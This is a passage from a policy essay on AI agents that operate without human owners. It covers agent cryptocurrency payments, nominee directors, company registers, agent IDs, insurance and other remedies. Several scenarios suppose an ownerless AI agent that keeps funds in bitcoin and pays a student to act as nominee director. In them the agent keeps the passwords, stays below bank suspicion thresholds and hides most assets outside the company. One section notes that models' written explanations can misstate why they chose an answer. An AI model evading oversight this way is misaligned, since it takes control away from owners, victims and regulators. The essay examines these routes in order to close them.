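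Businesses use a stricter arrangement. Solana Compass' *Solana Claims Top Spot on x402* reports that in August 2026 the corporate card company Ramp offered AI agent wallets to its more than 70,000 business customers, with agents spending against the company's budget. The source promotes the blockchain that Ramp chose, and the figure counts customers who could use the wallets, so it gives little indication of how many do. According to the data company Dune, an agent using a payment system from Stripe and Tempo can itself authorise a spending limit in advance.

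A company budget caps the loss without requiring anyone to review purchases. If an employer gives an agent $500 a month, the employer can lose at most that much each month, and a manager may reasonably decide that smaller amounts aren't worth reviewing. The travel firm reasons the same way about bookings, but here the payments are a few cents each.

Most of the AI agent payments that researchers can observe use x402, a system that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025. When a program requests something that costs money, such as a database query, the seller's server replies with a price. The program signs a payment with its wallet and sends the request again. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the network's fee. The buyer needs no account with the seller.

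### How much AI agents really spend

Publicity about x402 usually cites the number of payments. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments by September 2026 on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase runs. Of these, 87% were for between $0.0001 and $0.10. Payments across all blockchains totaled just over $50 million.

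Much of that activity was not trade. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over the 280 days to 23 June 2026. They checked whether the money reached anybody outside the payer's own group of linked wallets:

- In 21% of payments, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. These payments made up 54% of the value.
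- In 64%, the money moved between linked wallets.
- Only 15% went to recipients with no visible link to the payer.

Some of the middle group may be innocent, because a platform that holds wallets for many customers looks much like one person with many wallets. But the incentive to fake payments is strong. Facilitators pay the network fees, so inflating the count costs almost nothing. Ling and colleagues calculate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $356,000 in fees. They could trace only $187,861 to a service they could identify, and they estimate independent demand at no more than $20.3 million.

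In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026), who works for the blockchain-monitoring company TRM Labs, tried to find out how many of the payers were AI agents rather than ordinary scripts. He began with $52.7 million in payments and removed self-payments, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. A loose test, which accepted any payer making small payments of varying size, classed 7.5% of this as possibly from AI agents. A strict test required the pattern to last for months, and the payer to have either paid several sellers or joined a public register of agents. Only 0.6% passed, or about $154,000 over 16 months. The true figure could be higher, because an agent that always buys the same thing at the same price would look like a script.

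a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares two figures for one 30-day period: $24 million from x402's own website, which Bloomberg had reported, and about $3 million from the data firm Allium. The page comes from Andreessen's investment firm, which has money in cryptocurrency and every reason to prefer the larger number. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, found 11.64 million payments on Base in the 30 days before August 2026, worth $639,049 in total, or about five and a half cents each. The estimates below cover different periods and blockchains, and the monthly averages for Ling and colleagues come from dividing their totals.

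| Estimate | Dollars a month |
|---|---|
| x402's website | 24 million |
| Allium, same period | about 3 million |
| Ling and colleagues, all payments | 4.7 million |
| Ling and colleagues, independent demand | 20,000 to 2.2 million |
| Jin and colleagues, all payments | 640,000 |
| Hodge, probable AI agents | 5,000 to 11,000 |

Even the largest of these estimates is tiny compared with ordinary commerce, and the smallest is less than one programmer's salary. None of them includes what AI agents buy by card or through company accounts, so they are evidence about agents with their own wallets but little evidence of how much spending AI influences.

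### Programs that nobody owns

An American court has held that some software on a blockchain cannot be property. The case concerned Tornado Cash, a "mixer" that pooled many people's cryptocurrency so outsiders could not tell who had paid whom. In August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, banned Americans from using it, alleging that North Korean hackers had laundered money through it. Several users sued.

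On 26 November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a federal appeals court ruled for Tornado Cash users who had challenged the sanctions on the service. Two statutes allowed OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, to block "property". The court held that the service's unchangeable programs did not qualify because nobody could own them or exclude others from using them, as Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024) explains. Tornado Cash's developers had permanently given up the ability to change the programs, so not even they could stop anyone from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

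The ruling may be narrow. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that many DAOs keep some control over their programs, and the court's reasoning would not seem to protect those. The DAO that ran Ooki could suspend trading, for example. The court was also interpreting two sanctions statutes, which do not govern contracts or accidents.

Unlike Tornado Cash's programs, coins in an AI agent's wallet are property on the court's reasoning, because whoever has the key can exclude everybody else from them. Sanctions law would still be hard to apply to them if they had no owner, since the main statute covers property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest, and software is not a national of any country. The second step of the safeguard argument, that every asset has a human or human-owned owner, would fail for such a program and could fail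 for its coins.

### What a key does not provide

Marino (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argues that cryptocurrency makes new kinds of harm by AI agents possible, partly because of its autonomy and anonymity. Both depend on which coin the agent uses. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value paid through x402 was in USDC, a stablecoin, which is a token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed sum, in this case one dollar.

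Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze it at any address. When the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, Circle froze about $75,000 in USDC, although nobody could stop the mixer's programs from running. Payments on Base also depend on Coinbase, so the newsletter TFTC says every supposedly permissionless payment there requires trust in two companies.

A second obstacle is that exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into money in a bank account generally have to check their customers' identities. An AI agent has no passport, so it would need a human or a company to open the account, as ClawBank's agent Manfred presumably did.

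An agent that never exchanged its coins for dollars would still have to buy computing power. FintecDaily reports that calls to AI models are the largest category of x402 purchases, and the companies that sell them can refuse a customer or shut down a server. Few sellers accept payment from an unknown wallet. Coinbase's catalogue listed 25,163 items for sale on Base in June 2026, but Ling and colleagues traced them to only 811 recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

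An agent also cannot sue a thief. In March 2025 an attacker broke into the control panel of aixbt, an AI agent that posts about cryptocurrency, and made it send away about 55 Ether, worth roughly $100,000. A human or company that owned the stolen coins could sue, but if nobody owned them, nobody would have a claim. Taking unowned coins might not be theft under English law, which defines theft as taking property "belonging to another", although breaking into the computer would still be a crime.

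### A million dollars in USDC or in bitcoin

Suppose two AI agents each control $1 million, one in USDC and the other in bitcoin. Each harms somebody, and a court orders payment.

| | Agent with USDC | Agent with bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| Who can freeze the coins | Circle | Nobody |
| If a human has a copy of the key | The court can order that person to pay | The same |
| If no human has the key | Circle can stop the agent from spending | The court has nobody to order |
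| If the price of bitcoin halves | The agent still has $1 million | The agent has $500,000 |
| If a thief copies the key | Circle may freeze the coins in time | The coins are gone |

The court could punish a human who refused to hand over a key, but it could not fine or jail software. Only the companies that the agent with bitcoin deals with could restrict its spending. Bitcoin's ledger is public, so exchanges could refuse coins from the agent's address and server companies could refuse to serve it. Each company would have to know about the address and choose to act, and the agent would need only one willing seller. At $2,000 a month for servers and model calls, $1 million in bitcoin would last more than 40 years if bitcoin's price held steady.

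Circle's power over the first agent is a form of human control, but the agent's owner does not hold it. A woman whose agent took her savings would have to persuade Circle or a court to act before the agent spent the money or exchanged it for something else. Circle could also freeze the coins of an agent that had done exactly what its owner wanted.

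## Does a human who is only a name on paper satisfy the law?

An AI agent can hold cryptocurrency without anyone's permission, but it needs a human's name to open a bank account or register a British company. Some people will lend theirs for a fee. British authorities now check that such a person exists, but not that the person makes any decisions. American authorities have stopped collecting the names of the owners of most companies.

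### Nominees and the people behind them

A nominee holds an office or a share on paper while someone else decides. A nominee director signs the accounts and votes as instructed. A nominee shareholder is listed on the share register but usually promises, in a private document, to hold the shares for another person, who receives the dividends and directs the votes. That person is the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the company even if someone else is on the register. British law uses the term "person with significant control" for anyone who has more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint most of the board, or otherwise has significant influence.

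Many nominees are harmless, such as the stockbrokers who routinely hold shares in their own names for customers. Nominees become a problem when nobody can trace the person behind them. In December 2009 the authorities in Bangkok searched a plane and found North Korean weapons bound for Iran. A New Zealand shell company (one with no real business) had leased the plane, and its director on paper was Lu Zhang. A court convicted her on 74 counts of giving a false address but soon released her because she knew of no other crime, according to *Global Shell Games* by Findley, Nielson and Sharman. Investigators had used the register to find a real person, but she could not tell them who was responsible.

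### What a named director has to do

The UK's Companies Act 2006 holds nominee directors to the same duties as any other director, including independent judgment and reasonable care, skill and diligence. In a 1999 case about the collapse of Barings Bank, the judge held that directors must stay informed enough about the business to do their job and must supervise whatever they delegate. A director who signs everything the software prepares, without reading it, is therefore in breach from the start.

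Directors owe these duties to the company, so usually only the company can sue. In *Lexi Holdings v Luqman* (2009), two sisters sat on a lending company's board and did nothing while their brother, its managing director, took tens of millions of pounds. They knew he had convictions for dishonesty. The trial judge thought their inactivity had not caused the loss, but the Court of Appeal disagreed and held them liable.

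The company was insolvent by then, and its administrators brought the claim. If a nominee is the only director and the only shareholder, nobody inside the company has a reason to sue her while it pays its debts. After it fails, a liquidator can pursue her for the losses, and a court can ban her from being a director for two to fifteen years, though a ban means little to someone who never planned to run a company.

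Delaware law is easier on passive directors. Its courts find a breach of the duty of care only when directors are grossly negligent, and the statute lets corporations excuse directors from paying damages even then, which most large corporations' charters do. Directors remain liable for bad faith, which includes making no attempt to monitor the company. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for learning about food safety. A director who received a monthly summary that the AI manager wrote about itself would be much safer from liability than one who set up no reporting.

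Delaware lets an LLC's operating agreement go further and remove a manager's fiduciary duties entirely, leaving only a basic duty of good faith in carrying out the contract. A manager without fiduciary duties can lawfully be little more than a name.

Company Record's *Shadow Directors and the People the Register Doesn't Name* explains that British law recognises appointed directors, people who act as directors without an appointment, and "shadow" directors, whose instructions the board usually follows. Only appointed directors appear on the register and have to prove their identity, but a court can hold the others liable after a company fails.

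These rules work less well when software gives the instructions, because the Act defines a director and a shadow director as a "person", which software is not. A court would have to look for a human who had set the software's aims, and there may be none, or only a developer who has never heard of the company.

### Asking for an untraceable company

Police can trace the person behind a nominee only if somebody recorded who that person was. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, says authorities must be able to identify any company's beneficial owner. In practice, their ability to do so depends heavily on corporate service providers, firms that form companies for clients and often supply the nominees.

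Findley and colleagues first reported the experiment behind their book in 2012. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. They found the providers through Google searches. Each consultant said he wanted a company in order to pay less tax, limit liability and keep his affairs confidential, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents he would need.

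The emails came in several versions. The ordinary customer lived in one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Sweden. A second customer came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. A third was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia, a combination meant to suggest terrorist financing. Other versions mentioned the FATF's rule, warned of penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality. The researchers assigned the versions to firms at random, so that differences in the answers would come from the emails and not from the kinds of firm.

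A provider complied fully if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports about 2,800 replies. Roughly a quarter asked for certified documents, 26% accepted weaker proof, 22% asked for no identification, and the rest refused the business.

Unexpectedly, providers in tax havens were the least likely to offer a company without asking for any identification. On average, a customer would have had to approach 25 of them to get such an offer, compared with 12 providers in developing countries and 8 in developed ones. No provider in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made one. American incorporation services were more willing to make such an offer than providers in any other country except Kenya, and only 10 of 1,722 firms in the American sample asked for certified documents.

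The effect of the risk signals was weaker than the rules intend. These are shares of all the emails in the international sample, which left out most American firms:

| Customer | No identification needed | Certified identification required | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| Warned of penalties | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
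| Offered extra money | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |

The corruption signal made providers less likely to reply but, unlike a terrorism signal, did not make an untraceable company harder to get. In the American sample, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service in an email cut the share of providers who asked for no identification from 11.1% to 7.6%, while mentioning the FATF changed little. Providers may pay more attention to an authority that can audit them.

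The study's design has limits. No complete list of providers exists, so the sample was not random. The researchers never bought a company, and some providers might have asked for a passport before taking payment. Half the international emails and 77% of the American ones got no reply, which could have been a way of turning away suspicious customers. To test this, the researchers wrote to the silent firms under another name, asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that message too, so suspicion probably explains little of the silence.

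On the question of nominees, the experiment's more important limit is that it would have counted a provider as fully compliant for collecting a certified passport from a paid stand-in. It measured whether providers would identify their customers, but could not measure whether those customers would make the decisions.

The researchers repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. The share of emails that got an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that got a request for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, though refusals became more common. The second sample contained different firms, so the researchers treat the comparison as tentative. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman also formed shell companies and asked the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. The 2022 paper reports that the banks, too, hardly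 distinguished between risky and harmless customers.

### Britain checks who its directors are

For years Companies House, which keeps the UK's company register, recorded whatever people filed. One listed owner was "Mr Jesus Christ", living in "Heaven". Since 18 November 2025, new directors must verify their identity before taking office, and people with significant control must do so within 14 days of registration. Existing directors had to verify theirs when their company next filed its annual confirmation statement. According to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026), about 90% of live companies had complied after a year, and the checks had prompted more than 75,000 corrections to personal data.

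ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) reports that by 11 November 2026, people had verified 12.18 million appointments, about 83% of those on the register. Courts had convicted 131 defendants of failing to file confirmation statements in cases where an unverified identity made the offence worse. Their fines totalled £32,745, an average of £250 each.

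The checks seem to have exposed some invented directors. *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought*, an analysis by the software company Shareflo, found 33,675 companies with overdue statements and at least one director who showed no sign of having verified their identity. Realtid's *Kalle Anka i styrelsen* (2026) points out that a late filing does not prove a director is fake. Some of these companies may have closed down or forgotten to file.

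Real people who lend their names are a different problem. Tax Policy Associates' *How criminals use “muppets” to commit corporate fraud* (2025) describes directors, often recruited through Facebook, who front companies they do not control. It predicted that fraudsters would recruit more of them once fake identities became harder to register. The fraud expert Graham Barrow said this was already happening when the checks began, with people being paid £500 to become a "ghost director", according to Biometric Update's *Mandatory identity verification for UK companies goes live*. That figure is one specialist's estimate, and it is far below the price quoted in the shell company experiment. There, one American provider told the supposed charity worker that finding someone in Florida to put their name on a company would cost at least $5,000 a month.

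In September 2026, in the first prosecutions over unverified directors, a court fined three directors between £80 and £307. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) explains that one of them, Marc Dillon, had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague go on acting as a director. A director can now commit an offence by failing to supervise a colleague's paperwork, but no equivalent offence covers a verified director who fails to supervise the software that runs the company.

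A missing identity check also does not stop a company from trading, because an unverified director's acts are not generally invalid, according to Gateley Legal's *Directors Prosecuted For Failing To Verify Their Identity* (2026). Penalties are even less of a threat to directors who live abroad. Tax Policy Associates (2025) argues that these directors are likely to ignore fines and that criminal prosecution is "out of the question" in practice.

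### The United States stops asking

The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit. A beneficial owner was any human who owned at least 25% of a company or exercised substantial control over it. The substantial-control test came closer than anything in state company law to identifying who actually made the decisions.

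In March 2025, an interim Treasury rule exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners, and a final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that only certain foreign companies registered to do business in an American state must still report, and they need not name owners who are US persons. FinCEN will also delete the information that Americans had already submitted, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

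The rule did not repeal the Act. Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* (2026) suggests the rule may not be permanent for American companies. A court or a later administration could restore reporting, but FinCEN would have to collect the deleted information again. For now, someone who wants to know who is behind a Delaware or Wyoming LLC has no federal register of owners to consult.

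### Hiring a human through an app

AI agents can already recruit people. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder Patricia Tani launched the website RentAHuman in February 2026. It lets an agent search for people by skill, location and price, post a task, and pay when someone completes it. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up by July, according to the platform's own count.

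Real use looks much smaller. Early on, the site claimed more than 70,000 members while researchers could find 83 visible profiles, according to Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* (2026), and a $40 job collecting a parcel drew 30 applicants but was still not done. A reporter who tried the site earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). Humans, not just machines, write some of the requests, as heise online's *Rent a human* notes.

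RentAHuman cites data collection for AI and robotics companies and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. These are ordinary commercial jobs, and according to JURIST, the hiring agent usually acts for a company or developer who connected it to the site, in which case a human principal exists. None of these accounts mentions anyone being hired as a company director.

The site still removes a practical obstacle, because someone who wanted a stand-in used to have to find and persuade one. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) makes this point about criminals, who have recruited helpers through dark-web forums, encrypted messages or personal contacts. An agent can now send the request through software.

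Suppose an AI agent that has lost its owner holds $1 million in bitcoin and pays a student £500 to set up a British company. She verifies her identity, names herself as the only director and shareholder, opens a bank account and gives the agent the login. She signs the company's accounts once a year. Everything on the register is true, because she exists, is the director and owns all the shares.

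The student also has more legal power than an ordinary nominee. A human who hires a nominee shareholder can ask a court to enforce the nominee's promise to hold the shares for him. Software cannot be the beneficiary of a trust and cannot sue, so she could change the passwords, close the company and perhaps keep the money. She would have to give up the money only if someone could show that the bitcoin belonged to them. In this respect AI's lack of legal personhood protects human control, because any person an AI agent hires can lawfully defy it.

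The named human has little reason to take over if she does not know what is in the account, or if the agent pays her more each year than she expects to gain by doing so. The agent could also keep most of its money in bitcoin, where her legal powers are of little use, and put only working funds into the company.

### What a duty would need beyond a name

To give the student real control, the law would have to make sure she understood the business. A regulator could ask a director to explain, without consulting the software, what the company sells, what it owes and why it recently changed suppliers. British law already expects this knowledge in principle, but courts usually test it only after a company has collapsed.

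A professional nominee may have very little time to understand each company. In the 1990s residents of Sark, a small Channel Island, held thousands of directorships, and in 1999 an English court disqualified a resident who had held more than a thousand. A director who worked 2,000 hours a year for 1,000 companies could give each one two hours. A limit on the number of directorships would catch this kind of nominee but not the student, who has only one company and plenty of spare time.

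The director would also need the power to stop the system. She would have to hold the passwords herself, give the bank its instructions, and be able to end the software contract. These powers are of little use to the owner of the bicycle-parts company if the business cannot survive without its AI manager. To address this, the law would have to require the company to show that people could run it without the AI for, say, a month. Many small firms would find that too expensive, and the cost would rise as the software took on more of the work.

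Finally, the director would need to have money at stake. Suppose a proper review costs her £200 a month in time, or £2,400 a year, and has a 2% chance each year of preventing a serious loss. Reviewing is worth it to her only if that loss would cost her personally more than £120,000. A £250 fine is far less than that, and the student does not have £120,000 for a court to take. The law could require directors to pay a deposit in advance, but people who can afford a large deposit are unlikely to sign for a stranger's software in return for £500. Honest founders of small companies would also struggle to pay it, and the law could not easily limit the requirement to companies run by software, because the register does not show which ones are.

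## Can the workarounds be closed?

No single rule would close all four workarounds: the company without an owner, the DAO, the cryptocurrency wallet and the paid nominee. A state cannot dissolve a wallet as it can a company, because a wallet has no charter, and passport checks at banks do not stop a nominee who has a passport. Legislators, registrars, insurers, banks and computing companies would each have to act, and most of the measures would also burden people who use AI lawfully.

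### Dissolving companies that have no members

A legislature could settle the dispute between Bayern and Scherer by providing that an LLC dissolves after 180 days without a member, regardless of its operating agreement. Two LLCs that owned each other would each still have a member, so the statute would also have to require that the chain of ownership end in a human. A court would have to appoint a human to wind the company up, since otherwise the software could keep running it for years while supposedly closing it.

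Requiring every company to trace its ownership to a human would cause trouble for harmless companies. Charities and universities own companies, and nobody owns a charity. The statute would have to accept any body with human governors, which brings back the question of whether the governors decide anything. A strict deadline for finding a new owner would also hurt families. If a baker who owns her LLC dies and her heirs spend a year in probate, the rule would close a bakery that still has customers and staff. Judges could extend the deadline while an executor looks for a new owner.

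A state would also struggle to find the companies it wanted to dissolve, because filings such as Ohio's do not name an LLC's members. An annual filing that named at least one human member or governor would give the registrar something to check. Britain already has part of this system. The registrar can strike off a company that stops filing, and its property then passes to the Crown, though the Crown could not spend the company's bitcoin without the key.

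Founders can charter an LLC in one permissive state and do business everywhere, so other states would need a rule for out-of-state companies. Many states already bar such companies from suing in their courts until they register, and could require them to name a human in order to register. That requirement would not affect a crypto wallet, an unregistered DAO or a company whose only member is a nominee.

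### Human control and readable decisions

Neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, want rules for AI systems as well as for companies. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre 2026) recommends that natural persons control AI systems, that the systems be registered, and that people be able to read the systems' decisions in court, so that nobody can use the software to avoid liability. Hoel and Aguirre fear that AI-run companies would be a short cut to AI rights. Hoel (2026) explains in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* that companies have acquired many of the rights of persons over the centuries, including the right to spend money on elections, and that an AI system that ran a company could use them all. He names proposals in Delaware as the danger for 2027.

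The effect of requiring control by a natural person would depend on how a statute defined control. If owning the shares were enough, the owner of the bicycle-parts company would qualify, even though she no longer knows who supplies her brake pads. A stricter definition would require that she be able to run the business without the software, and a regulator would have to examine how each firm operates to check this.

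Readable records of the software's decisions would help most after an accident. The cyclist with the broken leg has to prove that the company was careless or the software defective. A record showing that the software chose a supplier 40% cheaper, with no safety certificate on file, would be strong evidence. The same records would expose a nominee by showing that she had never decided anything. Companies could get rid of records that hurt their case, so courts would need the power to treat missing records as evidence against them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive already lets a court presume that a product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.

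The reasons an AI system gives for a decision are not always the real ones. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" on new questions, and their written explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. A court could rely on a log of what the software did, but should be more cautious about its explanation of why.

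Uruguay's government is preparing a modest register of the AI systems it uses. According to Búsqueda's *El Poder Ejecutivo ajusta el decreto*, a draft decree would make each body in the central administration list its authorised AI systems, with their suppliers, uses and risks, and name someone responsible for AI. Technology businesses object that the definitions are too broad and that conditions on state purchasing will in effect bind the sellers. Such a register would be easier to enforce than one meant to close the workarounds, because public bodies are easy to identify and the workarounds appeal to people who would rather not register.

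### Giving each agent an identity

A register needs some way to recognise the systems on it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system, such as one user's session with a chatbot, a unique identifier like the tail number on an aircraft. The identifier would be linked to information about that copy, including safety documents, past incidents, and the agents that it started or that started it. An ordinary access token identifies a user or device to one service, so it cannot show that the program misbehaving on one website is the same program that misbehaved on another.

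Chan and colleagues describe a scenario in which a user's agent starts several sub-agents through different companies and has them make fraudulent phone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID, which links to the original agent, and the police follow the links to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace internet addresses instead, so the IDs might only save time.

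The ID would not normally name the user. Chan and colleagues think naming the user may be appropriate only when the stakes are high, such as when a company connects an AI system to critical infrastructure, and that perhaps only the authorities should see the name. They suggest that governments or service providers could require IDs for large financial transactions and for services that let an agent contact people, such as telephone networks and sites for hiring workers. But they recommend only limited experiments, in which services might slow down agents without IDs but would still admit them.

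People could get round the ID scheme in several ways. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer has no company to issue its ID, though an automatic service could issue one. A user could copy one agent's instructions into a new agent by hand, which would break the link between them. The holder of an ID could lend it, or buy goods for an agent that has none, much as adults buy alcohol for teenagers. Someone could also steal an ID and leave an innocent user to take the blame. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that demanding an ID from every visitor would be easier for a service that expects only agents than for one that also serves people and ordinary software.

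Giving an agent a unique identity also does not identify a human responsible for it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours decentralized identifiers, which programs generate cryptographically and which are unique without a central issuer. With one of these, an agent that spends from a wallet or votes in a DAO could prove that it was the same agent as last week, but its counterparty would still not know whom to sue.

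*Law at the Speed of AI* notes that current technical protocols can show that somebody gave an agent permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. It proposes to supply that missing link with a registry that would tie every agent to an identified legal person. An agent acting on its own behalf could not register, and organisations in the scheme would turn away any agent that had lost its principal. Every copy would have its own entry under the agent that made it, and cancelling the original's authority would also cancel the copies'. The seventeen copies in Arbel and colleagues' story about the home internet connection would all have been traceable to the householder.

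But a company is also a legal person, so the registry could list a nominee's company as the responsible party without any further check. The proposal also gives little protection against people who stay outside the scheme, and its designers still have to test it in practice.

Official work on identity is at an early stage. The November 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too soon to tell whether identity schemes would be effective or practical on a large scale. In August 2026 *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Australian government commissioned, still listed agent identity standards as a gap for researchers and standards bodies to fill. Arbel and colleagues, who want a registry of AI-run companies, do not expect voluntary adoption to be enough.

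### Checks by payment firms and computing providers

Arbel and colleagues compare tying each AI act to a human with the rules that require banks to identify their customers. Regulators could extend those rules to companies that an agent with its own wallet cannot easily avoid, such as facilitators that process x402 payments and providers that rent out computing power.

Checks on tiny payments would cost more than the payments are worth. Jin and colleagues found that the average x402 payment was about five and a half cents. A facilitator that spent $2 on checking each new payer would need to handle 37 such payments before their total value matched the cost of the check. A threshold would solve that problem by letting a payer spend, say, $100 a month without identification. But an agent could then use many wallets, each below the limit, and the facilitator would have to detect which wallets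 belonged together.

Computing power is a better place to check, because capable AI systems need a steady supply of it and the bills are larger. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, partly to learn who was training powerful AI models. The Biden administration had not adopted the rule when it left office a year later. Such a rule would make it harder for an agent with bitcoin and no owner to keep running, although the agent could use a reseller or a provider in another country. It would also force dissidents and people without identity papers to trust the provider with their names or go without the service.

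A nominee would pass all these checks because she is a real person with a real passport. A provider would learn more only if it asked who gave her instructions.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would address the problem of companies too poor to pay for the harm they cause. The company in the earlier example, with $1 million in assets, had no reason to spend $60,000 to remove a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm.

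Suppose the law requires the company to buy $9 million of cover. If the company took no precaution, a break-even insurer would charge $90,000. With the company's own expected loss of $10,000, the total would be $100,000, so the company would do better to spend the $60,000 on the precaution. If the law required only $2 million of cover, the total would be $30,000 and the company would skip the precaution again. In this example, the rule changes the company's behaviour only when it requires more than $5 million of cover.

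The insurer also has to be able to tell whether the company takes the precaution. It has no reason to prefer a human monitor to a program that does the job equally well, so compulsory insurance might make AI-run companies safer without increasing human control.

Legislators could not make compulsory insurance work alone. Now that insurers are excluding generative AI from their policies, a duty to buy cover that nobody sells would amount to a ban. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly predicts that strict liability will discourage the use of AI agents unless users have a practical way to manage and insure the risk. Even if insurers returned, most small firms could not afford a premium in the tens of thousands. The law would have to base the required cover on the danger of the activity, so that an agent ordering brake pads needed far less than one controlling a chemical plant.

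An AI agent's owner who had no insurance would be hard to catch. The police can check a car's number plate against a database, but a comparable check on AI agents would depend on the identity schemes. A levy on insured agents could at least compensate victims of uninsured ones, as British motorists' premiums do for victims of untraceable drivers.

### A human with the power to stop the system

A nominee with no money and no knowledge of the business has little reason to intervene. Some scholars would judge her by her real power. In an article on Spanish and French law, Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta argues that a human signature is not enough for fault-based liability, which depends on whether the person had "a material capacity to control" the process and used it (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability*, 2026).

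This would be fair to people whose employers put them in an impossible position, and it addresses Elish's worry about moral crumple zones. On its own, though, it would reward companies for appointing people with no power, since those people could never be at fault. The law would therefore also have to punish companies for naming someone who could not stop the system.

Australia's defence department already has a rule of this kind, which requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each function that uses AI. Staff must document every transfer of that responsibility, and nobody may transfer it to a technology. An officer has superiors who know her and a career to lose, unlike a student who lends her name to a company for £500.

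A regulator could test whether the named human can stop the system by telling her to stop it for an hour and checking whether trading stopped. A nominee without the passwords would fail. A nominee who passed would be more than a name, because she could shut the business down, although she might never want to. An honest online shop would lose an hour's sales. A hospital or an electricity grid could not safely stop for an hour, so it would have to do the test on a copy of the system.

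### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Ownerless company | DAO | Wallet | Nominee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolution without members | Closes it where the law applies | Affects only DAOs registered as companies | No effect | No effect, since she is a member |
| Registration and agent IDs | Weak if the register accepts a company as the responsible party | Exposes AI voters if the DAO checks | Sellers can refuse an unregistered agent | Weak, since her company can register |
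| Decisions people can read | Helps victims prove their case | Helps if somebody kept the records | Little effect | Shows that she decided nothing |
| Checks by payment and computing firms | Forces it to name a human | Hinders payments into bank accounts | Strongest of the remedies | She passes |
| Compulsory insurance | Pays victims, if insurers will cover it | Reaches only registered DAOs | No effect | The insurer may discover her role |
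| A liable human who can stop the system | Forces it to appoint one | Reaches only DAOs that must name someone | No effect | Exposes her or gives her real power |

Closing the wallet workaround depends entirely on companies refusing to deal with an unidentified agent. A rule requiring someone to examine what a nominee does helps close the nominee workaround.

### One company against all the rules

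Suppose Britain, the EU and the United States adopted all of these measures and applied them to foreign companies that sell to their residents. An AI agent that no human owns or directs controls $5 million in USDC. It pays a student to form a company, with herself as the only director and shareholder, in a country with none of these rules. The company buys headphones from factories in Asia and sells them to shops in Europe.

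The dissolution rule does not help, because the company has a member. She can truthfully give her own name to the company's bank in London. The agent can register too, because on paper it acts for the company. The cloud provider sees a registered agent and a customer with a passport.

The bank may become suspicious if the agent moves too much money at once, since a student cannot easily explain where $5 million came from. If the agent puts in only $20,000 and lets the business grow from its profits, the bank has little reason to ask.

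The insurer has its own money at stake, so it is likely to ask harder questions, such as who checks the headphones for fire risk and who can recall them. The regulator would then test whether the student can stop the trading. If the agent has kept the passwords, she cannot, and the company loses its right to sell. To pass, the agent must give her real power over the company, so its safest response is to keep most of the USDC outside the company.

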